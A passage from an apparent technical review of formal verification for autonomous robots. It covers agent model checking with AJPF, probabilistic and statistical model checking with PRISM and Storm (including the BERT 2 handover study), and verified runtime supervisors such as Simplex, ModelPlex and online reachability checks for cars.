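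- If you have no belief that a person is here, and no squares are left to check, record this square as empty.
- If you believe a person is here, record that you have found someone and tell the lifting robot.
- If you have recorded every square as empty, record that you can leave.

AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has been in each of the nine squares.

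Suppose the person is in the middle square and the sensor misses them. The robot forms no belief about a person, so it records the square as empty and moves on. It does the same in the other squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves the person behind, yet it has satisfied both properties. Under the first rule, the robot believes a square is empty whenever it receives no report of a person, so a failed sensor would make it record every square as empty. The program also records the robot's new position just before it commands the motors to move, so a robot with jammed wheels could record visits to all nine squares without leaving the first.

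To show that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square as the person.
2. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
3. The person stays in one square.

If the robot never believed it saw anyone, it would come to believe it had visited every square. By the second assumption it would have been in the person's square, and by the first it would have seen them there, which is a contradiction. A logic prover confirmed the argument for the nine-square grid. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person might crawl from an unchecked square into one the robot has already checked.

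The same method covers the lifting robot. AJPF can show separately that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone, and that the lifter frees the person once it has received the message. Assuming that messages always arrive, these two results together show that the lifter frees anyone the searcher finds, so AJPF never has to search both robots' states together.

### Satellites, and errors that testing missed

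The rescue program was written as an illustration. A harder case was software that keeps satellites in formation, which its developers had not designed for verification and had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. Dennis and colleagues checked it on a laptop:

| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no broken thrusters: it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
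| One satellite, one thruster may break but repairs work: the same | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break: it eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites: it eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites: after a square, it eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

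Each result assumes that other parts of the system work, for instance that the satellite receives a route when it requests one, or that the followers report when they are in position.

The study's best evidence that checking decisions alone is worth the effort is that the analysis exposed gaps in the program. In one, a report of a newly broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. The researchers added plans for these cases. Testing finds such errors only if someone sends the right messages in the order that triggers them, whereas AJPF tries every order that its model of the inputs allows.

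Running the real program makes the search slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to verify a property that SPIN, a conventional model checker, verified in 65 seconds. The paper's own method translates agent programs into models for conventional tools, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. For three warehouse robots with three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states and took almost seven hours to generate and another 24 minutes to check, so growing state spaces remain a problem even with a faster checker.

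### Joining the decisions to the brakes

In the cruise-control study, a proof about an agent's decisions complements an earlier proof about a car's motion. Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that a car following another avoids a collision if it keeps a certain safe distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that tries to drive at the speed limit and, in a second version, follows the lane rules of the UK's Highway Code. They used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, and changes lane only when it believes that doing so is safe.

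The full argument that the car will not hit the one in front then runs as follows:

1. The car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe (AJPF).
2. If it believes the gap is safe, the gap really is at least the safe distance (an assumption about the sensors and the calculation).
3. A car that obeys the distance rule never hits the car in front (KeYmaera).

AJPF cannot detect a mistake in step 2. If a programmer left the reaction time out of the distance calculation, as the designers of the dynamic window algorithm did, the agent would still satisfy its property while driving too close. Steps 1 and 3 also do not fully match, because the distance rule requires the car to brake when the distance becomes too small, as well as not to accelerate. The agent has a plan for braking, but proving the property about acceleration does not show that the agent always brakes in time.

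Timing needs a separate tool, since AJPF has no clock. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied convoys in which a human drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. A vehicle can join only once the leader agrees, which happens only after the others have opened a space of about 17 m. AJPF took around 12 hours to verify the decisions of a single vehicle, including that it never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. The researchers then replaced each agent with a simple model of the messages it sends and receives. Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems, verified the timing of a leader and three followers in less than three seconds. It showed, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each manoeuvre stays within its expected time.

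A theorem in the same paper justifies combining the two results. AJPF checks the agent in an environment with no time limits, where a message may arrive after any delay. This covers everything that could happen in the timed system, so whatever AJPF proves also holds there. The theorem applies because no requirement combines a belief with a deadline, as "within five seconds the vehicle believes it has joined" would.

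AJPF checked the same program that controls the vehicles in simulation, which the team was also moving onto a real vehicle. But the program lacks two procedures that a convoy on a real motorway would need, one for coping with temporary communication delays and one for dissolving the convoy when the delays are too severe. With them included, AJPF could not verify any property. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about the stretch of road that each vehicle occupies or intends to enter.

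Sensors are harder to bring into such an argument. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, give each component of a robot a contract stating that if its input satisfies an assumption A, its output will eventually satisfy a guarantee G. Each component's guarantee must imply the assumption of the next. In their planetary rover example, a vision system feeds a route planner, and an agent picks the shortest route the planner offers. They can verify the agent formally but can only test the vision system. Any conclusion about where the rover actually goes therefore depends on those tests, however thorough the proof about the agent.

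### A verified stop for an inspection robot

*Safe-ROS*, published in November 2025 by Diana Benjumea, Marie Farrell and Louise Dennis, applies the approach to a robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner. It navigates with standard, unverified software, including a planner based on the dynamic window approach. A separate Gwendolen agent watches for one hazard. The robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

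The agent has a single plan. When the scanner reports something closer than 5 cm, the agent acquires the belief "too close", sends a stop signal and records the belief "stopped". A small program normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the motors, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.

AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The researchers also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to model the program that replaces the speed commands. Dafny proved that this model outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise forwards each command unchanged. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold.

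The AJPF result is weaker than the requirement. The property replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because AJPF cannot express deadlines. The plan also records "stopped" straight after sending the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped, so the property would hold even if the motors did not respond. The published extract of the checking environment generates the perception "stopped" but not "too close". Unless other code supplies "too close", the property is true only because its condition never arises.

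The proof also does not show that 5 cm is enough distance to stop. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.29 m/s. Justifying the threshold would require a proof about the robot's motion or measurements of the real robot.

Benjumea and colleagues list further gaps. Their proof does not cover sensor errors, late messages or unreliable motors. Nobody has verified the operating system or the software's Docker containers to the relevant safety standards. The agent and the navigation software share a computer and a laser scanner, although the design calls for them to be independent. Stopping may not make the robot safe if it is beside a radiation source. They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, and see more promise in behaviour that a cut-off cannot provide, such as returning to a door.

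### Robots without readable rules

All these studies depend on programs that store beliefs and follow written plans, and many robots do not work like that. If a car's neural network turns camera images directly into motor commands, the car has no stored belief that "the gap is safe", so engineers cannot even write down the property that it accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. The objection becomes more serious as developers hand more of a robot's work to large learned controllers. On this view, few companies will want to build the kind of robot that Dennis and colleagues have shown how to verify.

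Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, concedes that some problems are hard to express as rules, and that writing down the knowledge a rule-based program needs takes effort. But the designer chooses the technique. Where a wrong decision could kill someone, Luckcuck recommends readable rules for the high-level decisions, with learned components confined to tasks such as recognising objects. The rest of the system should keep a learned component's mistakes from spreading.

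*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) turns this advice into a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. All information passes through a central agent, which makes the decisions and can explain them. An inspector could ask why the robot cannot go to a certain point, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule forbids it. The design follows principles that Luckcuck and others wrote with staff of the UK's nuclear regulator, who want autonomous components to be as transparent and verifiable as possible.

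Readable rules also let people argue about what engineers have proved. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) verified that a simulated taxi that cannot avoid a crash steers towards the obstacle that will do the least damage. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it counts only damage to the taxi, not harm to pedestrians, and can object before the taxi is on the road.

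A regulator could therefore require a readable decision layer for dangerous work, and *Safe-ROS* suggests that the layer need not replace the existing controller. The weakness that the search robot exposed would remain, because an agent whose beliefs come from a neural network can follow every rule and still leave someone in the rubble. Engineers must also be able to write down the hazards. Benjumea and colleagues consider this often feasible in nuclear work, where operations are tightly constrained, but not always elsewhere.

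## Computing the probability of failure where certainty is out of reach

Dennis and colleagues could show that the search robot finds the person in the rubble only by assuming that its sensor never makes a mistake, which real sensors do. If the model allows even one missed reading in a million, the property "the robot never leaves anyone behind" becomes false, and a tool that outputs only true or false gives the same result for an excellent sensor as for a useless one. People cause a similar difficulty, because few guarantees about a robot that works with them hold if they might do anything. Researchers who take this problem seriously want engineers to compute the probability of failure and then decide whether it is acceptable.

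Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, say that modelling chance is essential in robotics, because robots work among people and unknown obstacles, and their sensors and motors are unreliable. Safety standards also often set requirements as an acceptable probability or rate of failure. With a probabilistic model, engineers can calculate a probability of failure before they build the robot, whereas measuring a failure rate from road miles requires a working vehicle. They can also change one component in the model and see how much the probability of failure falls.

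### Chains, choices and what the tools compute

In a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for which state comes next, regardless of how the system got there. A Markov decision process adds a choice of action in each state, and the action determines those probabilities. A policy specifies an action for every state, so fixing a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

The robot on the six-cell grid is a decision process. If it heads south from cell 0, it slips into the hazard with probability 0.1. If it doesn't slip, it lands in cell 3 or 4 and cannot reach the hazard from there. If it keeps trying to go east, it eventually enters the hazard. The probability of ever entering the hazard is therefore 0.1 under the best policy and 1 under the worst. PRISM's notation for these two probabilities is Pmin=? [F hazard] and Pmax=? [F hazard].

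The minimum probability of failure is the relevant figure if the designer controls the choice. If a pedestrian whose habits nobody has measured makes the choice, the maximum is the safe figure to use. A modeller can thus use probabilities where there are data and assume the worst elsewhere.

PRISM and Storm, another widely used tool, find these figures by solving one equation per state. The probability of reaching the hazard from a state is the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. In a decision process, it is the largest or smallest such average among the available actions. Tools often solve the equations by repeated approximation. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that a common rule for when to stop can produce arbitrarily wrong answers. Researchers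 have since fixed this problem in many settings.

A specification sets a probability threshold, such as P≥0.8 [F goal]. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82, which satisfies this specification but would fail one with a threshold of 0.9.

The method also works for robots with beliefs and plans. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) designed an agent whose program can be translated automatically into a Markov chain or Markov decision process for PRISM. Their theorems assume known probabilities for the agent's perceptions and the outcomes of its actions.

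### Sampling runs instead of searching states

Like ordinary model checkers, these tools fail on large models because they search the states exhaustively. Statistical model checking instead simulates many random runs of the model and counts how many satisfy the specification. It needs little memory, however many states the model has, but its result is an estimate with an error bound.

A formula from 1959, the Okamoto bound, gives a sufficient number of runs k:

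k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence requires k = 18,445 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this interval always lies inside the one from the older formula.

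Many tools have used methods that have a higher error rate than stated. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of ten tools and found that only two used a proven method to estimate a probability to a precision chosen in advance. PRISM's sampling mode was among the other eight.

Even a correct method has trouble with rare failures. If a robot fails once in 100,000 runs, there is an 83% chance that 18,445 simulated runs will contain no failure. A simulator also needs a way to make choices, and Budde and colleagues made them at random in their experiments. Random choices give an estimate of average behaviour, which may be far from the worst case.

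### Three sensors that must agree

Suppose a robot lets go of an object only when three sensors all report that a person is ready to take it. If the person is ready and each sensor is independently right 95% of the time, all three are right on 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of tries.

If the robot can try three times and the tries are also independent, all three fail with probability 0.143 × 0.143 × 0.143, or 0.29%, so the handover succeeds 99.7% of the time. With no limit on the number of tries, the success probability p satisfies p = 0.857 + 0.143p, so p = 1.

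But a blocked camera is usually still blocked a moment later. If the cause of the first failure persists, later tries fail too, and the success rate stays at 85.7% however often the robot tries. A factory that requires 95% would then reject the robot, although it would accept it if the tries were independent. In the model, the difference may be a single line that determines whether each try gets a new random outcome. PRISM would compute the probability correctly under either assumption, but only observation of the real sensors can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

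The probability of failure can depend heavily on whether sensors fail independently. Consider a robot that stops if any one of three sensors detects an obstacle, where each sensor misses 5% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss one obstacle in 8,000. If the misses always have a common cause, such as fog, all three miss one in 20, which is 400 times as many.

Engineers know little about how such faults combine. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, laser scanners and radar, and finds no earlier systematic catalogue of how different kinds of fault interact. Using several neural networks does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports preliminary evidence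 that these errors can be related even when the networks use different sources of data, although the finding does not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

In a study at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, researchers found this mistake in a model by comparing the model with a real robot. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) describes the robot, BERT 2, which has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person says they are ready too, then looks at the part and pulls gently. The robot checks the person's gaze, the pressure on its fingers and the position of the person's hand, and lets go if all three are right.

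The team set two alternative requirements for the share of handovers that should succeed: 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. They then used three techniques:

- **Model checking.** They wrote a PRISM model of about 300 lines, with separate modules for the robot, the person, the sensors and a clock. Having no measurements, they guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The modelled person never loses interest and always looks, pulls and holds correctly.
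- **Simulation.** The robot's real control code ran in a simulator with three-dimensional physics and a simplified human head and hand.
- **Trials.** Ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the real robot after a practice session.

The results at each stage were:

| Technique | What was new at this stage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Guessed sensor accuracy | 100.0% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | Original physical settings | 80% |
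| Real robot, 100 trials | Ten volunteers | 88% |
| Simulation, 500 runs | Settings tuned to match the trials | 87.8% |
| PRISM | Sensor error rates from the trials | 100.0% |
| PRISM | Each sensor's result fixed once per handover | 90.0% |
| PRISM | Dropped parts added | 88.2% |
| PRISM | Software crash added | 88.0% |

The first PRISM result was actually 99.9995%. The modelled robot repeatedly checked its sensors for up to 100 seconds, and each check had a new chance to succeed, so it almost never ran out of time. On this evidence, the robot met both requirements.

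The simulated robot failed the stricter one because it dropped the part in a fifth of the runs, a possibility the PRISM model did not include. The drops were mostly an error in the simulation, which had used placeholder values for properties such as weight and the strength of the robot's joints. When the team had the real robot pick up and carry the part 100 times, it dropped it only three times.

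In the trials, 12 handovers failed. The robot dropped the part twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times and misjudged the hand's position three times. The team gave the simulator more realistic physical values and made it lose track of the part about as often as the real system did. By trial and error, they also lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1, until the simulated and real failure rates roughly matched.

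Putting the measured error rates into PRISM changed almost nothing, which led the team to the main fault in the model. They had measured how often a sensor failed during a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to every reading. Once the model held each sensor's result constant for the whole handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the dropped parts lowered it to 88.2%. The last change accounted for a crash seen only in the simulator, where the robot's control code had failed once in 500 runs because it could not reach the motion planner.

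The three techniques now gave results within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and all three showed that the robot met the laboratory's requirement but not the factory's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had fitted both models to the trials. The final PRISM figure is the product of four success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three came from the trials. Only new trials could have tested the models' predictions. Webster and colleagues concede that the trials alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that the agreement justifies more confidence in it. The earlier disagreements were arguably more useful, since they exposed errors in both models and a crash that the trials had missed.

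The 88% is uncertain too. If the 100 trials were independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true rate would be about 80% to 94%, all below the factory's 95%. But four volunteers had no failures, while one had four of the twelve. The team traced the pressure failures to people who pulled more gently than usual, and someone who pulls gently once may well do so again. A different group of ten could therefore produce a noticeably different rate.

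### One sentence, several requirements

The team also had to turn each written requirement into a formula for PRISM, an automatic check for the simulator, and a criterion observers could apply in the laboratory. These three versions did not always mean the same thing.

The PRISM formula counts a handover as successful when the robot lets go, even if the person then drops the part. The simulator's check originally began only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready, so it missed parts that fell earlier. The team rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the part.

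Another requirement was that the robot hand over the object if the human is ready. In the simulator, "ready" meant the sensors reported the person as ready, and the robot passed in all 446 cases. In the laboratory, it meant the person was actually ready, and the robot passed in 88 of 98. The simulator's version tested only whether the robot acted on its sensor readings, much as the belief properties in AJPF do.

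The opposite requirement, that the robot shall not hand over the object if the human is not ready, matters more for safety. Every volunteer was ready in every trial, so the trials did not test it. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the requirement would be met. But the modelled person always behaves correctly, and the team set the chance of a sensor wrongly reporting "ready" to zero because no such error occurred in the trials. The model therefore left out cases where a faulty sensor would make the robot let go too soon.

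Another requirement, that the robot must decide "within a threshold of time", did not specify the threshold. After consulting the robot's users, the team chose two seconds for releasing the part. Their formula counts the two seconds only from when the robot has found all three conditions satisfied, so it does not limit how long the person may wait before then.

PRISM could not check the requirements about speed and distance because the model included neither. The real robot broke the rule about starting at restricted speed in 20 of 98 trials. A model detailed enough to catch this would have had many more states. The final model had only 15,623 states, and once PRISM had built it, checking the success rate took less than a second.

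### Checking the robots people build now

Engineers wrote the handover model by hand, which is slow and error-prone. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work for robots that use ROS 2, a popular framework for connecting a robot's programs. Many of these robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of checks and tasks that the software runs through repeatedly. AS2FM takes the robot's actual behaviour tree as input, but engineers still describe the other programs and the surroundings as state machines. The tool then translates everything into a model for SMC Storm, a statistical model checker.

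The test case was an assembly robot that sometimes drops a block. The specification required the robot either to finish moving the block or, if it gave up, to start a recovery routine in time. SMC Storm estimated the probability of meeting this requirement at 0.499. In the recorded runs, the robot checked for a fallen block only before it began to move, and in the model the block fell half the time. The team replaced one element of the tree so that the robot kept checking, and the estimate rose to 1.

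The figure of 0.499 is a poor guide to how a real robot would perform, because it depends mostly on how often the block falls in the model. The low value still helped the engineers find a design error that would matter however often the block fell. The result of 1 is not a proof, because the error bound was 0.01 with 95% confidence. Roughly one failure in a hundred could therefore remain, and Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare cases.

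The check took less than a second. In a separate comparison, the running time grew in proportion to grid size, while that of BehaVerify, an exhaustive tool for behaviour trees, grew exponentially. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to size 110.

Other tools make assumptions that may not hold for a robot in long service. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (Ghiorzi and Tacchella, 2026) assumes that the probabilities in its robot models stay the same over time. This assumption fails if a gripper wears out or a person gets used to the robot.

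### Letting the tool choose the policy

Engineers can use the tool to compute the policy with the highest probability of success, instead of checking a finished robot. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift towards this use. Engineers can also make the tool balance several aims, such as saving battery power and finishing quickly. One project built the method into the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes, so that the software computed new policies as the robots' maps changed. Another used it for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, and in a sea trial the computed policies did better than ones designed by hand. Researchers have also begun to include the uncertainty of neural perception in such models.

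In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, by Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025), a language model turns a description in ordinary English into logical rules. A person checks the rules, and a program uses them to build a decision process from which Storm computes the policy. In one test, a robot arm offered blocks on a tray and a person chose one to build with. The model gave nearer blocks a higher probability of being chosen. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, each attempted the structure twice and succeeded both times.

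Experts still had to supply the probabilities, because the language model could not work them out. Even the policy with the highest chance of success may fail often. In a simulated factory, where a vehicle had to pass groups of workers without an emergency stop, that policy succeeded in every run of three tests but in only 1.5% and 7% of runs in two harder ones.

In human-robot interaction, the person is usually the hardest part to model. In *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020) include human physiology in a model that combines decisions with continuous change, and estimate probabilities by sampling. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) leave some of the person's behaviour open instead of guessing its probabilities. They treat the robot and the person as two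 players in a game and use PRISM to find the robot's best policy.

Designers can take a similar approach when they are unsure about the robot's surroundings. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) describes a search for one policy that works in several possible environments, for instance when nobody knows where the robot will start. Finding such a policy is harder than finding one for a single known environment, and the result covers only the environments the designer included.

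## The view that a small verified supervisor should watch the robot as it runs

Engineers usually finish a model before they deploy the robot, which may then encounter a floor, a person or a fault that the model left out. Its software will probably change too. Bohrer and colleagues consider it impractical to verify a control program again after every change, because proofs about arbitrary programs still need human help. They would leave the main program unverified and instead verify a much smaller supervisor that checks each decision while the robot runs and overrules unsafe ones.

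This approach extends proof to robots whose main software nobody can verify, perhaps because it is a large neural network, a rushed update or a supplier's secret code. Only the supervisor has to be correct, and engineers can often keep it when they replace everything else. The supervisor can also test assumptions that a proof made before deployment relies on, such as the strength of the brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents such supervision as a practical complement to other evidence where complete proofs about realistic learned systems remain infeasible.

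### Controller, monitor, fallback

Most supervisors follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it was originally meant to let engineers safely test new controllers on dangerous equipment. The main controller does the robot's job well but has no safety guarantee. The fallback controller is simple enough to prove safe, and often only stops the robot. A runtime monitor decides which one controls the motors.

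A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs a gap of 1.31 m from a wall before it may accelerate. If its planner commands more speed at 1.50 m, the monitor lets the command through. If the planner does so at 1.25 m, the monitor applies full braking instead, and the robot stops after 1.00 m with 25 cm to spare. The monitor brakes whatever the reason for the bad command, so nobody has to analyse the planner.

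The monitor must act well before the robot violates the property it protects. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can often be suspended when something goes wrong, but nobody can undo what a moving car has already done. The monitor therefore has to check the stopping distance, which the invariant in the ground-robot proof also includes.

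Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the main controller. If it does so too readily, the robot may switch rapidly back and forth, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand can repeat the mistake in the dynamic window algorithm and leave out the reaction time. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, avoids this by generating the monitor from a model already proved safe, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex as a way to carry a safety proof from a model to a real machine.

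The monitor's question is whether the model has at least one run that leads from the last measured state to the present one. In differential dynamic logic this is a formula of the form ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), where α is the model, x stands for its variables and x⁺ for the new measurements. A robot has no time to search for such runs, so ModelPlex uses a proof to turn the formula into plain arithmetic beforehand. For the robot that must stop at a point on a line, the result amounts to two checks:

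- Controller check: the chosen speed v is 0, or d ≥ T·V and 0 ≤ v ≤ V.
- Physics check: the time t since the decision is at most T, and the new distance is d − v·t.

As before, V is 2 m/s and T is 0.1 s. If the software commands 1.5 m/s when the stopping point is 0.15 m away, the controller check fails, because 0.15 is less than 0.2. Now suppose the robot is 1.00 m away and the software commands 2 m/s, which is allowed. After 0.1 s the distance should be 0.80 m. If the sensor reads 0.74 m, perhaps because the floor slopes or the stopping point has moved, the physics check fails and the safety proof no longer covers the robot.

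A system can fail a physics check and still be safe. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball, using a model where the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. The theorem is that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed at each bounce, so it fails the checks, although it is even less likely to rise too high.

The checks also differ in timing. The controller check runs before a command reaches the motors, so the monitor can discard a bad command and use the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this preserves the invariant. The physics check can only compare the model with motion that has already happened. They prove that the fallback would have kept the robot safe if it had acted from the start of the cycle in which the motion departed from the model, but the monitor detects the departure only at the end of that cycle.

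ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers, which no robot's processor can handle in reasonable time. Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy, a toolchain that replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. VeriPhy then translates the monitor into CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, which turns it into machine code. Theorem provers check every stage. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports tests of the resulting code in a driving simulator and on a ground robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

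### A simulated car and its monitor

Bohrer and colleagues ran the simulator tests in their waypoint study, which applied the method to a car that steers and accelerates. A planner gives the car a series of waypoints joined by lines and arcs, with a minimum and maximum speed for each waypoint. In this study, the car counts as safe if it stays within a tolerance ε of the path and obeys the speed limits at the waypoints. The planner is responsible for avoiding collisions.

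On a straight road, a car that would exceed the next waypoint's maximum speed L may choose the acceleration a only if

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − L²)/(2B) + ε ≤ the distance to the waypoint

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before its next decision. The fraction is the distance it then needs to slow down to L with its strongest braking, B. Suppose a car at 8 m/s is about to accelerate at 2 m/s², decides every 0.1 s, brakes at up to 4 m/s² and must pass the waypoint at no more than 4 m/s. With a tolerance of 1 m, the waypoint must be at least 8.2 m away. A similar test checks that the car can reach the minimum speed, and both tests require extra distance on curves.

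The safety proof in KeYmaera X took 279 human interactions. The liveness proof, which shows that a car still moving towards its waypoint can always reach it within the speed limits, took another 589. The prover carried out 53,883 steps automatically for the safety proof and 225,607 for the liveness proof. Most of the human work was simplifying formulas so that the automation could continue. As with the ground-robot theorem, the same proofs cover other cars of this type, and VeriPhy extends the safety guarantee to the monitor's machine code.

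The team then drove a car in AirSim, a simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model's. One controller switched between hard left and hard right, and another steered in proportion to the car's error, with three speed settings. Amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The tolerance was 1 m, and full braking was the fallback. Physics checks failed this often:

| Course | Hard left or right | Proportional, slow | Proportional, medium | Proportional, fast | Human |
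|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 36.8% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 18.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Fast, wide curves | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 66% | 48% |

The controller checks failed much less often, between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time, and no run violated the safety property.

These results support the claim that a supervisor can usually let an ordinary controller run without intervening. Neither controller had been formally verified, yet their choices nearly always passed the supervisor's check. The team also needed no new proof when it changed controllers or speeds.

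But when a physics check fails, the car brakes, in the paper's words, "albeit without the strong guarantee" that otherwise covers it. On the fast course, the checks failed two thirds of the time. No violations occurred during those periods, but that is test evidence from one simulator and does not follow from the theorem. Bohrer and colleagues had said that a successful simulation should satisfy the checks a large majority of the time, a standard the fast course did not meet. The car averaged 29.5 m/s there, about the same as the human drivers, so any braking the alarms triggered cannot have slowed it much.

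The guarantees also assume perfect sensing, and AirSim does not explicitly simulate sensor errors. Bohrer and colleagues suggest a more detailed model to reduce the failures. A larger tolerance would also help, but it would let the car stray farther from its path. People who want the motion proved in advance can take the high failure rates as a warning that a simple model may seldom fit a fast car. Supporters of supervision can reply that this mismatch would have gone unnoticed without the monitor.

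### Checking each plan on the road

A monitor derived from one model checks the robot against rules fixed beforehand. Althoff and Dolan (2014) argue in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* that this is unsuitable for traffic because no two situations are alike. Their car verifies each manoeuvre while it drives.

The car's planner proposes a manoeuvre, and the verifier adds a stop in a safe place at the end. The verifier then computes every position the car could occupy on the way, given sensor noise, bumps and imperfect steering, and every position other road users could occupy at the same moments. If these regions never overlap and the car stays on the road, the car may carry out the plan. Otherwise it keeps to the previous plan, which ends in a verified stop. The car therefore always has a fallback, provided the predictions behind the previous plan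 still hold.

Althoff and Dolan tested this on a converted Cadillac at a former steelworks in Pittsburgh. The car changed lanes and back at 7.5 m/s, 14 times on a stretch with potholes and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the oncoming traffic existed only in software, so a failure could not cause a real crash. The verifier accepted the manoeuvre when an oncoming car was 110 to 120 m away. It rejected the manoeuvre at 85 to 95 m, and the car kept to its earlier plan of stopping behind the obstacle. In another scenario, the virtual driver left the correct lane partway through. The verifier stopped assuming that this driver would obey the rules, and confirmed that the test car could brake to a halt before the other car could reach it.

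The verification assumes that:

- the sensors detect every relevant road user
- the models include every behaviour that matters
- the bounds on errors are wide enough, or wide enough with a stated probability
- other drivers obey traffic rules until the car detects a violation

The test shows how hard it is to satisfy the assumption about error bounds. For position and heading, the researchers used the range that contains 99.7% of normally distributed sensor errors, so about three readings in a thousand would fall outside it. They left bounds on road disturbances for future work to establish through extensive driving.

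Verification was also too slow for emergencies. A laptop took 4.2 s to check a manoeuvre that lasted 7.5 s, and the car would travel more than 30 m in that time. When a child steps into the road, the car needs an answer within about 0.1 s. Althoff and Dolan planned to store verified evasive manoeuvres for such emergencies. Heß, Althoff and Sattel developed a similar method, which verifies short pieces of motion beforehand so that the robot can join them together as it drives.

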